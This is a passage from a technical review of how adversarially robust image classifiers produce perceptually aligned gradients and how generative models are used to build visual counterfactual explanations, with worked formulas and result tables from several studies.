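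### Following the gradient to another class

To move a photograph x towards a target class t, researchers use PGD with the step

δ_{k+1} = Proj_ε(δ_k − η ∇L(x + δ_k, t))

where η is the step size. Subtracting the gradient lowers the loss for class t and so raises its probability. The projection Proj_ε leaves the total change alone if its length is at most ε, and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖. With a limit of 40, for example, a change of length 50 shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction.

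The limit is much larger than in training, so that the picture can change visibly. For nine groups of ImageNet animals, such as dogs, birds and crabs, Tsipras and colleagues used a limit of 1 in training and 40 when making the pictures. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale.

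Tsipras and colleagues changed photographs to raise the loss for the correct class as far as the limit on the changes allowed, without choosing a target class. With an ordinary classifier, the result looked like a noisy version of the photograph, but with robust classifiers it often looked like an example of another class. The limit was the same for all the classifiers, so the difference comes from the training. Researchers say that robust classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradients changes an image in ways people recognise as belonging to the class.

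### Horses into zebras

Santurkar and colleagues used targeted PGD to turn horses into zebras, apples into oranges and summer landscapes into winter ones, and to do the reverse. For each pair they trained a separate robust ResNet-50 on just those two kinds of picture. PGD took 80 steps of size 0.5, with the total change to the image limited to 60. It mainly changed colours and textures, such as a zebra's stripes. A single robust network trained on all of ImageNet could also move horses towards "zebra" and apples towards "orange".

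These pairs are a poor test of whether a classifier has learned an object's form, because the photograph already contains everything the two classes share, such as the horse's body or the apple's round shape. A classifier that had learned only where stripes belong on an animal could turn the horse into the same zebra.

Turning a dog into a bird or a crab requires new parts. Santurkar and colleagues show changes between the nine animal groups that resemble the target class, but these took 500 steps and allowed a distance of up to 300 from the original image. Two images of this size can be at most 388 apart, so the limit was very loose. Little of the original photograph has to survive, and the results may be closer to new images of the target class than to edits of the original.

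Santurkar and colleagues trained another horse–zebra classifier to resist small changes to each pixel value, rather than changes of limited total length. Turning zebras into horses with this classifier did not work as expected, apparently because it associated horses with blue sky. The team suggests that a two-class task can be too easy, because the background may be enough to solve it, and recommends training on richer datasets.

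Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on faint cues, but not from relying on cues outside the object. A blue sky, for example, is a large, plainly visible feature that a tiny change to the image cannot add or remove.

A test with missing regions gives somewhat better evidence about form. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a 60 by 60 pixel patch of a photograph with its average colour, then optimised the image for its class while penalising changes outside the patch. Many of the repaired pictures closely resembled the originals, which requires putting suitable content in the right place. But the surrounding pixels help by showing where outlines and textures lead, and some repairs were clearly wrong.

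### Generating images from random seeds

The same method can generate new pictures. Since gradient steps from a fixed starting image always give the same result, Santurkar and colleagues drew a random seed for each picture from

N(μ_y, Σ_y)

The seeds are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y of the training photographs in class y. To make the calculation manageable, the distribution was fitted to photographs shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, and the seeds were then enlarged. PGD took 60 steps of size 1 towards the class, staying within a distance of 40 from the seed.

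A seed already contains typical colours of the class in typical places. The finished image is at most a distance of 40 from its seed, less than a third of the usual distance between photographs, so much of its colour and layout may come from the seed. Finer features, such as fur or feathers, are easier to attribute to the classifier. Santurkar and colleagues also turned rough hand-drawn sketches, which supplied an outline but little texture, into realistic-looking animals.

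They compared their images with those from BigGAN, then a leading image generator, using two measures that disagreed. One is the Inception Score:

IS = exp(E_x KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

Here p(y|x) is the distribution over classes that a separate classifier, Inception, assigns to an image x. The average of these distributions over all the images is p(y), and KL measures how much the two differ. The score is high if Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With ten equally common classes, the score is 10 if Inception is completely confident about every image and 5 if it always splits its probability evenly between two classes.

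The other measure is FID, which compares whole sets of images.

| ImageNet images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Training photographs | 331.9 | – |

Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers. Inception therefore tends to classify them with high confidence. BigGAN's training rewards images that another network cannot tell apart from photographs, which favours a low FID. The Inception Score also ignores variety within a class. A set containing one exaggerated picture per class, copied fifty times, could reach the maximum score of 1,000, but the set's FID would be poor. The robust classifier's higher Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that its images were more realistic than BigGAN's. On CIFAR-10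 the robust classifier did not even have the higher Inception Score, with 7.5 against 9.2.

The comparison is now of historical interest. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports an FID of 1.11 and an Inception Score of 282.0. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes adversarial training as lacking generative ability and adds a generative objective to it. Robust gradients can still help other generators, as Bojan, Sellam and colleagues found when they used them to correct a generator's images in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026).

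The robust ImageNet classifier was only 45 per cent accurate, compared with 77.3 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50 used in DeepInversion. Evidently, a classifier can produce recognisable images of a class without being good at distinguishing that class from similar ones. For example, a classifier that confuses two breeds of terrier is less accurate, but its pictures of either breed may look no less like dogs.

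### Why do the gradients match what people see?

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) treats robustness as a prior on the features a network can learn. A classifier that must ignore image changes too small for people to notice has to rely on features closer to those that people use.

One experiment altered a photograph until a network's representation of it, the activations in the last layer before the class scores, nearly matched that of a completely different photograph. An almost invisible change was enough with an ordinary network, but with a robust network the altered image came to resemble the other photograph. This worked even for photographs from classes outside the training data, so the robust network's representation contains more than the cues for the trained classes.

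Random weights can also give good reconstructions, so comparing two networks of the same design is more informative than judging the quality of any one image. The comparison shows that adversarial training changes which differences between images affect the representation. This explains the absence of noise better than it explains the recognisable features, because a feature can be too large for a tiny change to remove and still mean nothing to people.

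Adversarial training is not the only way to get such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + n)], n ~ N(0, σ²I)

The network f was trained on photographs with random noise added, not on adversarial examples. In the main experiment, the noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.5, half the full brightness range, which is strong enough to hide faint patterns but not broad shapes. Running PGD on this network, with the gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, produced images that resembled the target class.

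With σ = 1, PGD tended to produce a single object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features around the image. Some images, such as a "solar dish" made of several overlapping dishes, still lacked overall coherence. The experiment does not isolate the effect of training, because averaging over noisy copies during the optimisation also suppresses fine patterns.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that covers both kinds of training. They assume that natural images form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. From any photograph, some directions lead along the surface to other natural images and the rest lead off it, so the gradient g has a part along the surface, g_on, and a part off it, g_off.

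A small random change u alters the classifier's output by about g·u. On average, the off-surface part of the noise accounts for this share of the squared change:

‖g_off‖² / (‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²)

The same fraction measures how much of the gradient points off the surface. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 4, the fraction is 16/25, or 0.64. Shortening g_off to 1 reduces it to 0.1. A classifier that hardly responds to off-surface noise must therefore have a gradient that points mostly along the surface, so a small step along the gradient leads towards another natural image.

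Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier needs g_on to distinguish real photographs. Training can shorten g_off with little loss of accuracy, as with the neighbouring weights of 0.01 and −0.01. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to off-surface changes fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. The gradients also became more similar to those of a diffusion model trained on the images. With even stronger training, both this similarity and the classifier's accuracy declined.

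This explanation is more specific than the one by Engstrom and colleagues, because it predicts that too much robustness makes the gradients worse. It also fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that class regions are lower-dimensional in more robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect. They also used another network's activations, rather than human judgements, to measure similarity.

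They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient has no component in the parts of an image unrelated to the class. If legs do not help to separate horses from zebras, following the ideal gradient does not change them. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people precisely when they highlight only the parts that distinguish the classes. On this account, a recognisable gradient need not contain a whole object, and a classifier can have perceptually aligned gradients even if it has learned only cues.

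*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) gives a related explanation in terms of energy, a quantity that is low when the class score is high. Training that produced a larger region of low energy around real photographs gave better images, especially in detail and overall shape. That method used the class score instead of the probability. Kaur and colleagues also found that the score gave more convincing pictures than the probability did.

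### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

If robustness and aligned gradients are closely connected, training for aligned gradients should make a classifier more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without training on any altered images. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

λ Σ_t [1 − cos(∇S_t(x), g(x, t))]

The term is small when the gradient of each class score S_t points in nearly the same direction as a reference gradient g. In the most principled version, g came from a diffusion model, which estimates one direction that makes an image more likely as a member of the class and another that makes it more likely as an image of any kind. Subtracting the second direction from the first gives g. In the crudest version, g pointed from the training image to one arbitrary photograph of the target class.

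Ganz and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with changes of length up to 0.5. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% |
| Gradients matched to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% |
| Gradients pointed at one photograph per class | 79.46% | 46.63% |

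Increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the classifier more robust. This is good evidence that the connection is not just a side effect of adversarial training. The result also agrees with the formula from Srinivas and colleagues, in which having a gradient along the surface and resisting off-surface noise are the same thing.

The last row suggests that a classifier can be robust without an accurate representation of the class. A single photograph cannot show every pose and colour of a dog, yet using one as the reference gave most of the robustness. Directions that resemble differences between real images may be enough to make a classifier robust.

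### Small changes that alter what people see

Most of this evidence relies on researchers looking at example images, but Gaziv and colleagues measured what other people saw. They took photographs from nine animal categories and used PGD to move each photograph towards each of the other eight categories. They computed some of the changes with an ordinary ResNet-50 and the rest with three robust ones, trained with limits of 1, 3 and 10.

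Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose one of the nine categories. They corrected the results for random answers, which they estimated from trials with simple shapes.

With changes limited to 30, images guided by the robust network trained at 3 led people to report the target category 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. Changes guided by the ordinary network had no targeted effect, and neither did a control that blended in a photograph of the target category within the same limit.

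In a separate test, the optimiser only had to move the image away from its original category. Viewers then reported a different category about 90 per cent of the time, and this rate changed little across display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

These changes are visible, but small compared with the distance between photographs. A change of length 30, spread evenly, alters each value by about 20 brightness levels. Gaziv and colleagues chose this limit because random noise of the same length does not stop people from recognising objects. Changes of that length made using the robust network have a much greater effect on what people recognise.

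When the method started from uniform noise, people still reported the target class 70 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that robust gradients can add features people associate with a class even when the starting image contains no animal. It is weaker evidence that they add the animal's whole form, because participants had to choose one of nine categories, and a beak or a patch of feathers could be enough for "bird". Gaziv and colleagues note that the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

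### What does a smooth morph prove?

The smoothness of a morph proves very little about the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues made their sequences by mixing the original photograph with the final PGD image in gradually changing proportions, which gives a smooth sequence for any two images. Their sequences looked plausible because the final image still matched the photograph's layout. Successive PGD images are also bound to be similar, since a step of length 0.5 changes each value by only about a third of a brightness level.

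As a picture gradually changes, the classifier and a viewer may change their answers at different points. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did for the same disruption. The classifier may therefore assign an image to the new class while people still see the old one, and much of the visible transformation may come afterwards.

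The changes in the image are better evidence of what the classifier has learned. If PGD adds stripes to a horse, the stripes raise the robust classifier's zebra score, and they can't have come from a generator or smoothness penalty because neither was used. If the legs stay the same, the morph does not show whether the classifier has learned anything about legs.

A convincing morph also does not show that the classifier and people generally agree about the class. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the images BigGAN can generate for ones that two robust ImageNet classifiers assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such images using four classifiers, and 60 people chose between the two classes for each image they saw. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the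 other participants 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, but matched each classifier's answer only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent.

The average had to be near 50 per cent, because the two classifiers always disagreed and a person could side with only one of them. It is more informative that none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

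Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only near natural images, and their pictures were not limited to that region. A morph follows one path away from one photograph, so it shows little about the other images the classifier would accept. Reznik and colleagues used classifiers trained to resist small changes to each pixel value, and Gaziv and colleagues found networks of that type less effective for changing what people see. Networks trained against changes limited in total size, rather than pixel by pixel, might therefore agree with people more often.

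A robust morph also cannot replace a morph from an ordinary classifier, because the two networks have different weights and may rely on different features even when they give the same answer. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary classifier relies on thousands of weak features that the robust one does not use. If turning a horse into a zebra with a robust network adds stripes, an ordinary network may use stripes too, but it may also identify zebras by faint patterns that no robust morph would show.

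## What do generative models add to changing an image's class?

Generative models let researchers use an ordinary classifier, rather than a robust one, to make visible edits to a photograph. The classifier's gradient guides the edit towards the new class, and the generative model keeps the image realistic. The result, called a visual counterfactual, is a realistic, minimally changed version of the image that the classifier assigns to another class. If a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, a counterfactual for a photograph of a horse might show the same horse with stripes.

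### What makes a good counterfactual?

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, list three requirements for changing an image's class. The classifier must give the new class a high probability, the image must look natural, and the edit must be the smallest meaningful change that achieves this. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, add that people must be able to understand the edit. In their example, a face is on the borderline between smiling and serious. A faint change to unrelated pixels might be enough to change the classifier's decision, but a clear change to the mouth alone would explain more.

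The usual way to search for a counterfactual x' of a photograph x is to minimise

d(x, x') + λ L(x', t)

where d is a distance, L is low when the classifier assigns x' to the target class t, and λ balances the two. Szegedy and colleagues minimised essentially the same objective to find adversarial examples, so an invisible pattern satisfies it too. Realism has to come from a better distance measure or from a generative model that restricts the images the optimiser can reach.

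### Finding single attributes with a GAN

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, a method for finding individual attributes that change a classifier's output. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from photographs. The generator, a version of StyleGAN2, builds each image from a list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which control a single attribute, such as the shape of an animal's ears.

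The classifier takes part in the GAN's training. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the generator reconstructs the photograph from this code and the classifier's output. Training penalises the generator if the classifier responds differently to the reconstruction and the original. A search procedure called AttFind then does the following:

1. It raises and lowers each style coordinate in turn, for many images, and records how much the target class's score changes.
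2. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect.
3. It sets aside the images for which this coordinate alone had a large effect.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or it has found enough coordinates.

Lang and colleagues measured how often altering up to ten of these attributes changed the classifier's decision. They also tried a GAN trained without the classifier.

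| Classifier | GAN trained with the classifier | GAN trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% |

The retinal result shows that a generator can leave out a cue entirely. Without the classifier, the GAN produced only healthy-looking retinas, so changing its coordinates could not add the signs of disease.

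Lang and colleagues had to change 40 attributes to reverse 94 per cent of the classifier's decisions between cats and dogs, which they explain by the large visual differences between the two animals. This suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on one easily changed cue. It may still not have learned how the attributes fit together, because a classifier that only added up the evidence from ears, eyes and mouths could give the same result.

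People could usually recognise the attributes. All participants used the word "glasses" when describing the main coordinate for perceived age. Lang and colleagues stress that such an edit explains the classifier's output and may reveal a bias in its training, rather than a real link between glasses and age.

### How ACE filters out adversarial changes

Most recent methods use a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Such a model learns to reverse a process that mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε,

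x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. A network estimates the noise in x_t, and the program removes some of it at each step until a clean image remains. Starting from pure noise gives a new image, while starting from a partly noised photograph preserves its broad layout and redraws the details.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, place this process in front of the classifier as a filter, F. Their method, ACE, minimises L(F(x'), t) + λ d(x', x) in five steps:

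1. The program makes a copy x' of the photograph, adds a moderate amount of noise and denoises it. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, it uses 5 of the model's 50 noise levels.
2. The classifier processes the denoised copy, and the program calculates the loss for the target class.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the classifier and then through every denoising step to the pixels of x'.
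4. The program changes x' with a PGD step that has no distance limit, while the penalty d discourages large changes. It repeats steps 1 to 4 fifty times.
5. It marks the areas where x' differs most from the photograph, redraws them with the diffusion model and restores the original pixels everywhere else.

The filter works against adversarial changes because they are faint compared with the added noise. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and ᾱ is 0.9, a pattern two brightness levels strong has a size of about 0.015 after mixing, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Noise alone might not hide the pattern from the classifier, since its effect can add up over thousands of pixels. But the denoiser has learned to reconstruct photographs, which rarely contain such a pattern, so it tends to remove the pattern along with the noise. The pattern then hardly affects the classifier's output,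 so the gradient for adding it is small. A change such as a raised corner of the mouth survives denoising, so the optimiser can still use it.

On CelebA, ACE changed the classifier's decision for at least 95 per cent of images. It did less well on three pairs of ImageNet classes. For zebras and sorrels (chestnut horses), it succeeded on 81 per cent of images with a penalty on squared distance and 47 per cent with one on absolute distance. Jeanneret and colleagues say that such classes remain a challenge, partly because the classifier also uses the context of an image. So the edit may need to change more than the animal's coat.

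### Combining a robust and an ordinary gradient

Augustin and colleagues guide the denoising itself instead of filtering an edited photograph. They add noise up to step 100 of 200, then shift the image towards the target class at each denoising step. A penalty keeps the result close to the original. With an ordinary classifier, this made little visible difference to the image, so they added a robust classifier.

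Let v be a direction of length one along the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the robust gradient lies within 30 degrees of v, the program follows the robust gradient. Otherwise it follows

u = cos(30°) v + sin(30°) r

where r has length one and points along the part of the robust gradient that is perpendicular to v. Since cos(30°) is about 0.87, a small step along u still raises the log-probability 87 per cent as fast as a step of the same length along v. The method therefore keeps moving towards the ordinary classifier's target class, but half a unit of every step comes from another network.

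This makes it hard to attribute the visible changes to the ordinary classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two gradients for 100 images over 100 steps and found angles above 60 degrees in 97.73 per cent of cases. Two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so wide angles alone are not surprising. But Farid and colleagues also found that the ordinary classifier had little influence on how the finished images looked. Its gradient alone produced almost no visible change, so most of the recognisable content probably comes from the robust network.

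The visible changes may come from the robust classifier even when the method has a high success rate. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) applied the method to seven classifiers. It reached the target class for 95 per cent of images with ConvNeXt and 90 per cent with Swin, two accurate ordinary classifiers, but for none with a randomly initialised AlexNet. The edits changed the trained classifiers' predictions, but a faint pattern from the ordinary classifier's gradient could have done this while the robust classifier's gradient produced the visible leopard spots.

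### Smaller edits and smoother paths

Recent work has made the edits much smaller and faster to produce. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the photograph with noise once, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and keeps the noise level fixed. A network predicts a clean image in one step, and the classifier's gradient is then used to change the noisy version. For smiles on CelebA, the program finds the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, keeps the largest connected group and expands it slightly. Visible changes can appear only in this region. The program stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, or after 15 updates.

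Zeng and colleagues compared FiRe with *MaskDiME* (2026), which also uses the classifier's gradients to decide where edits may appear. On the CelebA smile task, both methods changed the classifier's decision every time. FiRe altered 1.71 facial attributes on average, compared with 2.78 for MaskDiME, and had an FID of 0.69, compared with 0.71. It made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, both methods succeeded every time at a task that involved removing a pacemaker, and FiRe had the lower FID, 17.4 compared with 22.0.

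These are good results for editing, but restricting the edit to one connected region limits the explanation. A classifier might use both the mouth and the background to detect a smile, but a FiRe counterfactual would usually show only one of them. Stopping early has a similar effect, because the program does not search for other cues after finding a sufficient edit.

A realistic edit can also be adversarial. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found images within a GAN's range that the classifier assigned to the new class but that still looked like the old one. They trained classifiers on pairs of animal types from AFHQ, a collection of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. REVISE, an older method, changed 98 per cent of the decisions, but its images, measured by a robust network's features, were on average still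 closer to other classes than to real examples of the target class.

Their own method optimises a whole path of images. The path initially runs from the photograph to a real example of the target class, and the program adjusts the images in between to minimise

E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k/δt) ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖²

Here x_i is the i-th image on the path, h_k gives the activations in layer k of a robust network, w_k is the layer's weight and δt is the spacing between images. Squaring the distances favours even steps. If two steps cover a total distance of 6, steps of 3 and 3 give a sum of squares of 18, while steps of 5 and 1 give 26.

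In a second phase, the program lets the far end of the path move and adds the classification loss. It repeatedly moves that end back to the image nearest the original that the classifier still assigns to the target class. On AFHQ, this changed 95 per cent of the decisions, slightly fewer than REVISE, but the results were much closer to real target-class examples. A version of FID that uses the robust network's features was 9.1, compared with 28.3 for the next best method.

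The first phase produces a complete and convincing path from a cat to a dog without using the ordinary classifier. The dog's form comes from the GAN and the photograph at the far end of this path, while the robust network determines how the cat turns into the dog. The ordinary classifier mainly affects where the final path ends.

### Can the generative model mislead?

A generative model can add features that the classifier ignores. This is the main objection to visual counterfactuals, and it also applies to class images made with a generator. Jeanneret and colleagues note that denoising may change a person's hairstyle when the goal is only to change the smile. ACE's last step restores most areas changed in this way, but it doesn't remove extra features within the edited area.

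The same problem can arise without any denoising. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) change a classifier's internal activations to favour a new class, then use a linear formula to convert the changed activations into a code for an image generator. They fit the formula to thousands of generated images per class. If the activations contain no information about a feature, the formula can only fill it in with whatever usually appears alongside the features the activations contain.

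A generative model can also hide cues that the classifier uses. ACE's filter removes faint patterns by design, even though an ordinary classifier may rely on them for real photographs. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, go further and penalise changes to features that merely correlate with the class. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on these features but consider changing them less useful. That may be reasonable for giving people advice, but it is unsuitable for finding out which cues a classifier has learned.

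*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into a diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the image to match. On the CelebA face dataset, this method changed the target attribute in 97.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.8 per cent for a version of Augustin and colleagues' method, but its average pixel change was about 31 per cent smaller.

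Oueslati and colleagues then tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA. The older method succeeded in 74.8 per cent of cases and theirs in only 1.3 per cent, because their model had learned that the two attributes seldom occur together. They present the low rate as evidence that their method respects the data, but it is a serious omission in an explanation of a classifier, since the older method's images show that the classifier often recognises a beard on a woman's face. When used to make a face male, their model also removed make-up, whether or not a classifier would need that change.

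*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) avoids the problem by using only the classifier, without a generative model, to determine the changes. But the method requires a robust classifier, so it cannot explain an ordinary one.

### Do sparse edits help?

One reply is to favour edits that change few features, since each extra change is another opportunity for the generative model to add something irrelevant. Bender and colleagues use a separate network to measure how much each attribute changes, then calculate

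sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change)

If four attributes change by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the sparsity is about 0.92. If all four change equally, it is 0.

A classifier may use several correlated features. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie raised this problem in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced DiME, a method that applies the classifier's gradient during denoising. They found that the usual measure of sparsity conflicts with detecting spurious correlations. If a smile classifier also responds to red cheeks, a counterfactual that reddens them explains the classifier better but gets a worse sparsity score. Sparsity can therefore help rule out needless edits, but it does not establish that the classifier uses the features that were changed.

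### Planting a shortcut

A stronger test is to train a classifier on data with a known shortcut and check whether the counterfactuals reveal it. Bender and colleagues did this with three datasets. In a set of CelebA photographs, a copyright tag in the corner was correlated with smiling. In Square, an artificial dataset, the correct class depended on the brightness of a small square, but the classifier learned to use the background. In tissue images from Camelyon17, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

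A simulated user who knew the correct labels examined the counterfactuals and proposed new training data. Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier and tested it on images without the shortcut. They defined the gain as the share of errors that retraining removed. For example, if accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the error rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent, so the gain is 75 per cent.

| Method | Copyright tag | Square | Camelyon17 |
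|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 69.6% | 93.4% | 22.0% |
| ACE | 37.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 3.0% | 9.3% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME, a faster version of DiME | 8.3% | −3.3% | 16.3% |

Their own method, SCE, follows the gradients of a second network trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs. They train this network on altered images so that its gradients vary more smoothly. SCE also forces each new counterfactual for a photograph to differ from the previous ones, which makes it more likely to reveal several cues. For a classifier of blond hair, it showed that either darkening the hair or making the face look more masculine could change the decision.

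The second network raises the same question of attribution as the robust classifier of Augustin and colleagues. But SCE's network learns from the classifier's outputs, so it can inherit the classifier's shortcuts, and SCE accepts an edit only if it changes the original classifier's decision. In the Square test, SCE changed every decision, but only 2 per cent of them without the smoothing. Removing the diffusion model reduced the gain from 93.4 to 32.8 per cent. The generative model therefore made the shortcut easier to find in this case.

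The tests with planted shortcuts also show that a high success rate can be misleading. DiME changed 88.5 per cent of the decisions in the copyright-tag test, yet its counterfactuals were almost useless for correcting the classifier. Even SCE's results may not carry over to other cues, because tags and backgrounds are visible features that a diffusion model can easily draw. The tests did not include a faint pattern, which the model would probably remove.

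### Testing one edit at a time

The most direct check is to make each edit separately and see whether it changes the classifier's decision. StylEx does this by changing one style coordinate at a time, which can separate the effect of glasses from that of grey hair. But if one coordinate changes both because the generator has learned to correlate them, changing that coordinate doesn't separate their effects.

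Jeanneret and colleagues avoided this problem with real photographs. Many of their counterfactuals for an age classifier made people frown, so they photographed someone with and without a frown in the same setting. The frown changed the classifier's prediction from "young" to "old". Their counterfactuals for "smiling" had raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. In photographs, the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence.

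Each test used very few photographs, so the tests don't show how often the classifier makes these mistakes. But no generative model produced the final images, and the frown and the make-up were the only deliberate changes. A similar test for a zebra classifier would be to photograph a horse with and without a striped blanket. If the blanket changed the classification to "zebra", stripes would be enough to change the classification in that photograph, despite the horse's head, mane and tail.

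## Can a network trained only to separate classes know what they look like?

A classifier's training loss depends on how well it separates zebras from horses, not on whether its weights contain a description of either animal. Separating classes requires p(c|x), the probability of class c given the image x. What a class looks like is a matter of p(x|c), the probability of each possible image given the class. Bayes' rule connects the two:

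p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the frequency of the class and p(x) is the probability of the image among images of all classes.

### Features that cancel out

For two classes a and b, dividing one version of the rule by the other removes p(x):

p(a|x) / p(b|x) = [p(x|a) / p(x|b)] × [p(a) / p(b)]

Anything that multiplies p(x|a) and p(x|b) by the same factor makes no difference to the classification between a and b. Suppose a classifier separates breeds of dog, and within every breed 70 per cent of photographs show all four legs, independently of the other features. Four visible legs then contribute a factor of 0.7 to p(x|c) for every breed c, and the factor cancels. A perfect classifier can therefore ignore the legs. It could also confidently assign a breed to a picture of a dog with six legs, even though such a picture is extremely improbable for every breed.

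The prior in activation maximisation supplies what the classifier lacks, a model of p(x), or how likely an image is, as in the sampling method of Nguyen, Clune and colleagues. Montavon and colleagues recommend a weak prior for finding a classifier's faults, because a strong one can hide them. A weak prior is riskier for finding a typical example of a class that the classifier has learned correctly, because the optimiser may settle on an image far from any real one.

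### A class image can change a feature that the classes share

The dog example assumed that the legs were unrelated to the other features. If features are related, one of them can have the same distribution in two classes and still appear in a class image.

Consider a classifier with two inputs, the brightness of an animal's coat and the brightness of the ground. Animals in class A have coats one unit brighter on average than those in class B, while the ground is equally bright in both. The class means are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so they differ by (1, 0). Within each class both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because strong sunlight brightens the coat and the ground together. If the features are normally distributed and the classes equally common, the best classifier is linear, with weights

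w = Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B) = (1, −0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class and μ_A and μ_B are the class means. The negative weight corrects for the sunlight. The ground alone gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than chance, and the coat alone gives 69 per cent. Together they give 80 per cent.

With the squared penalty and λ = 0.5, the optimised image equals the weights, as in the four-pixel example. It shows a very bright coat on very dark ground. The second feature changes 80 per cent as much as the first, although the classes do not differ in it.

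| Image | Coat | Ground | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for class A | 2.78 | −2.22 | over 99.999% |
| Most typical of class A | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |

The optimised image is also a very unlikely member of class A. Its coat is 5 units brighter than the ground, about seven standard deviations above the class average of 0.5 (standard deviation 0.63).

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formula. The second weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the first, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If the coat's brightness varied twice as much as the ground's, the ground's weight would be 1.6 times the size of the coat's.

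### Weights and patterns

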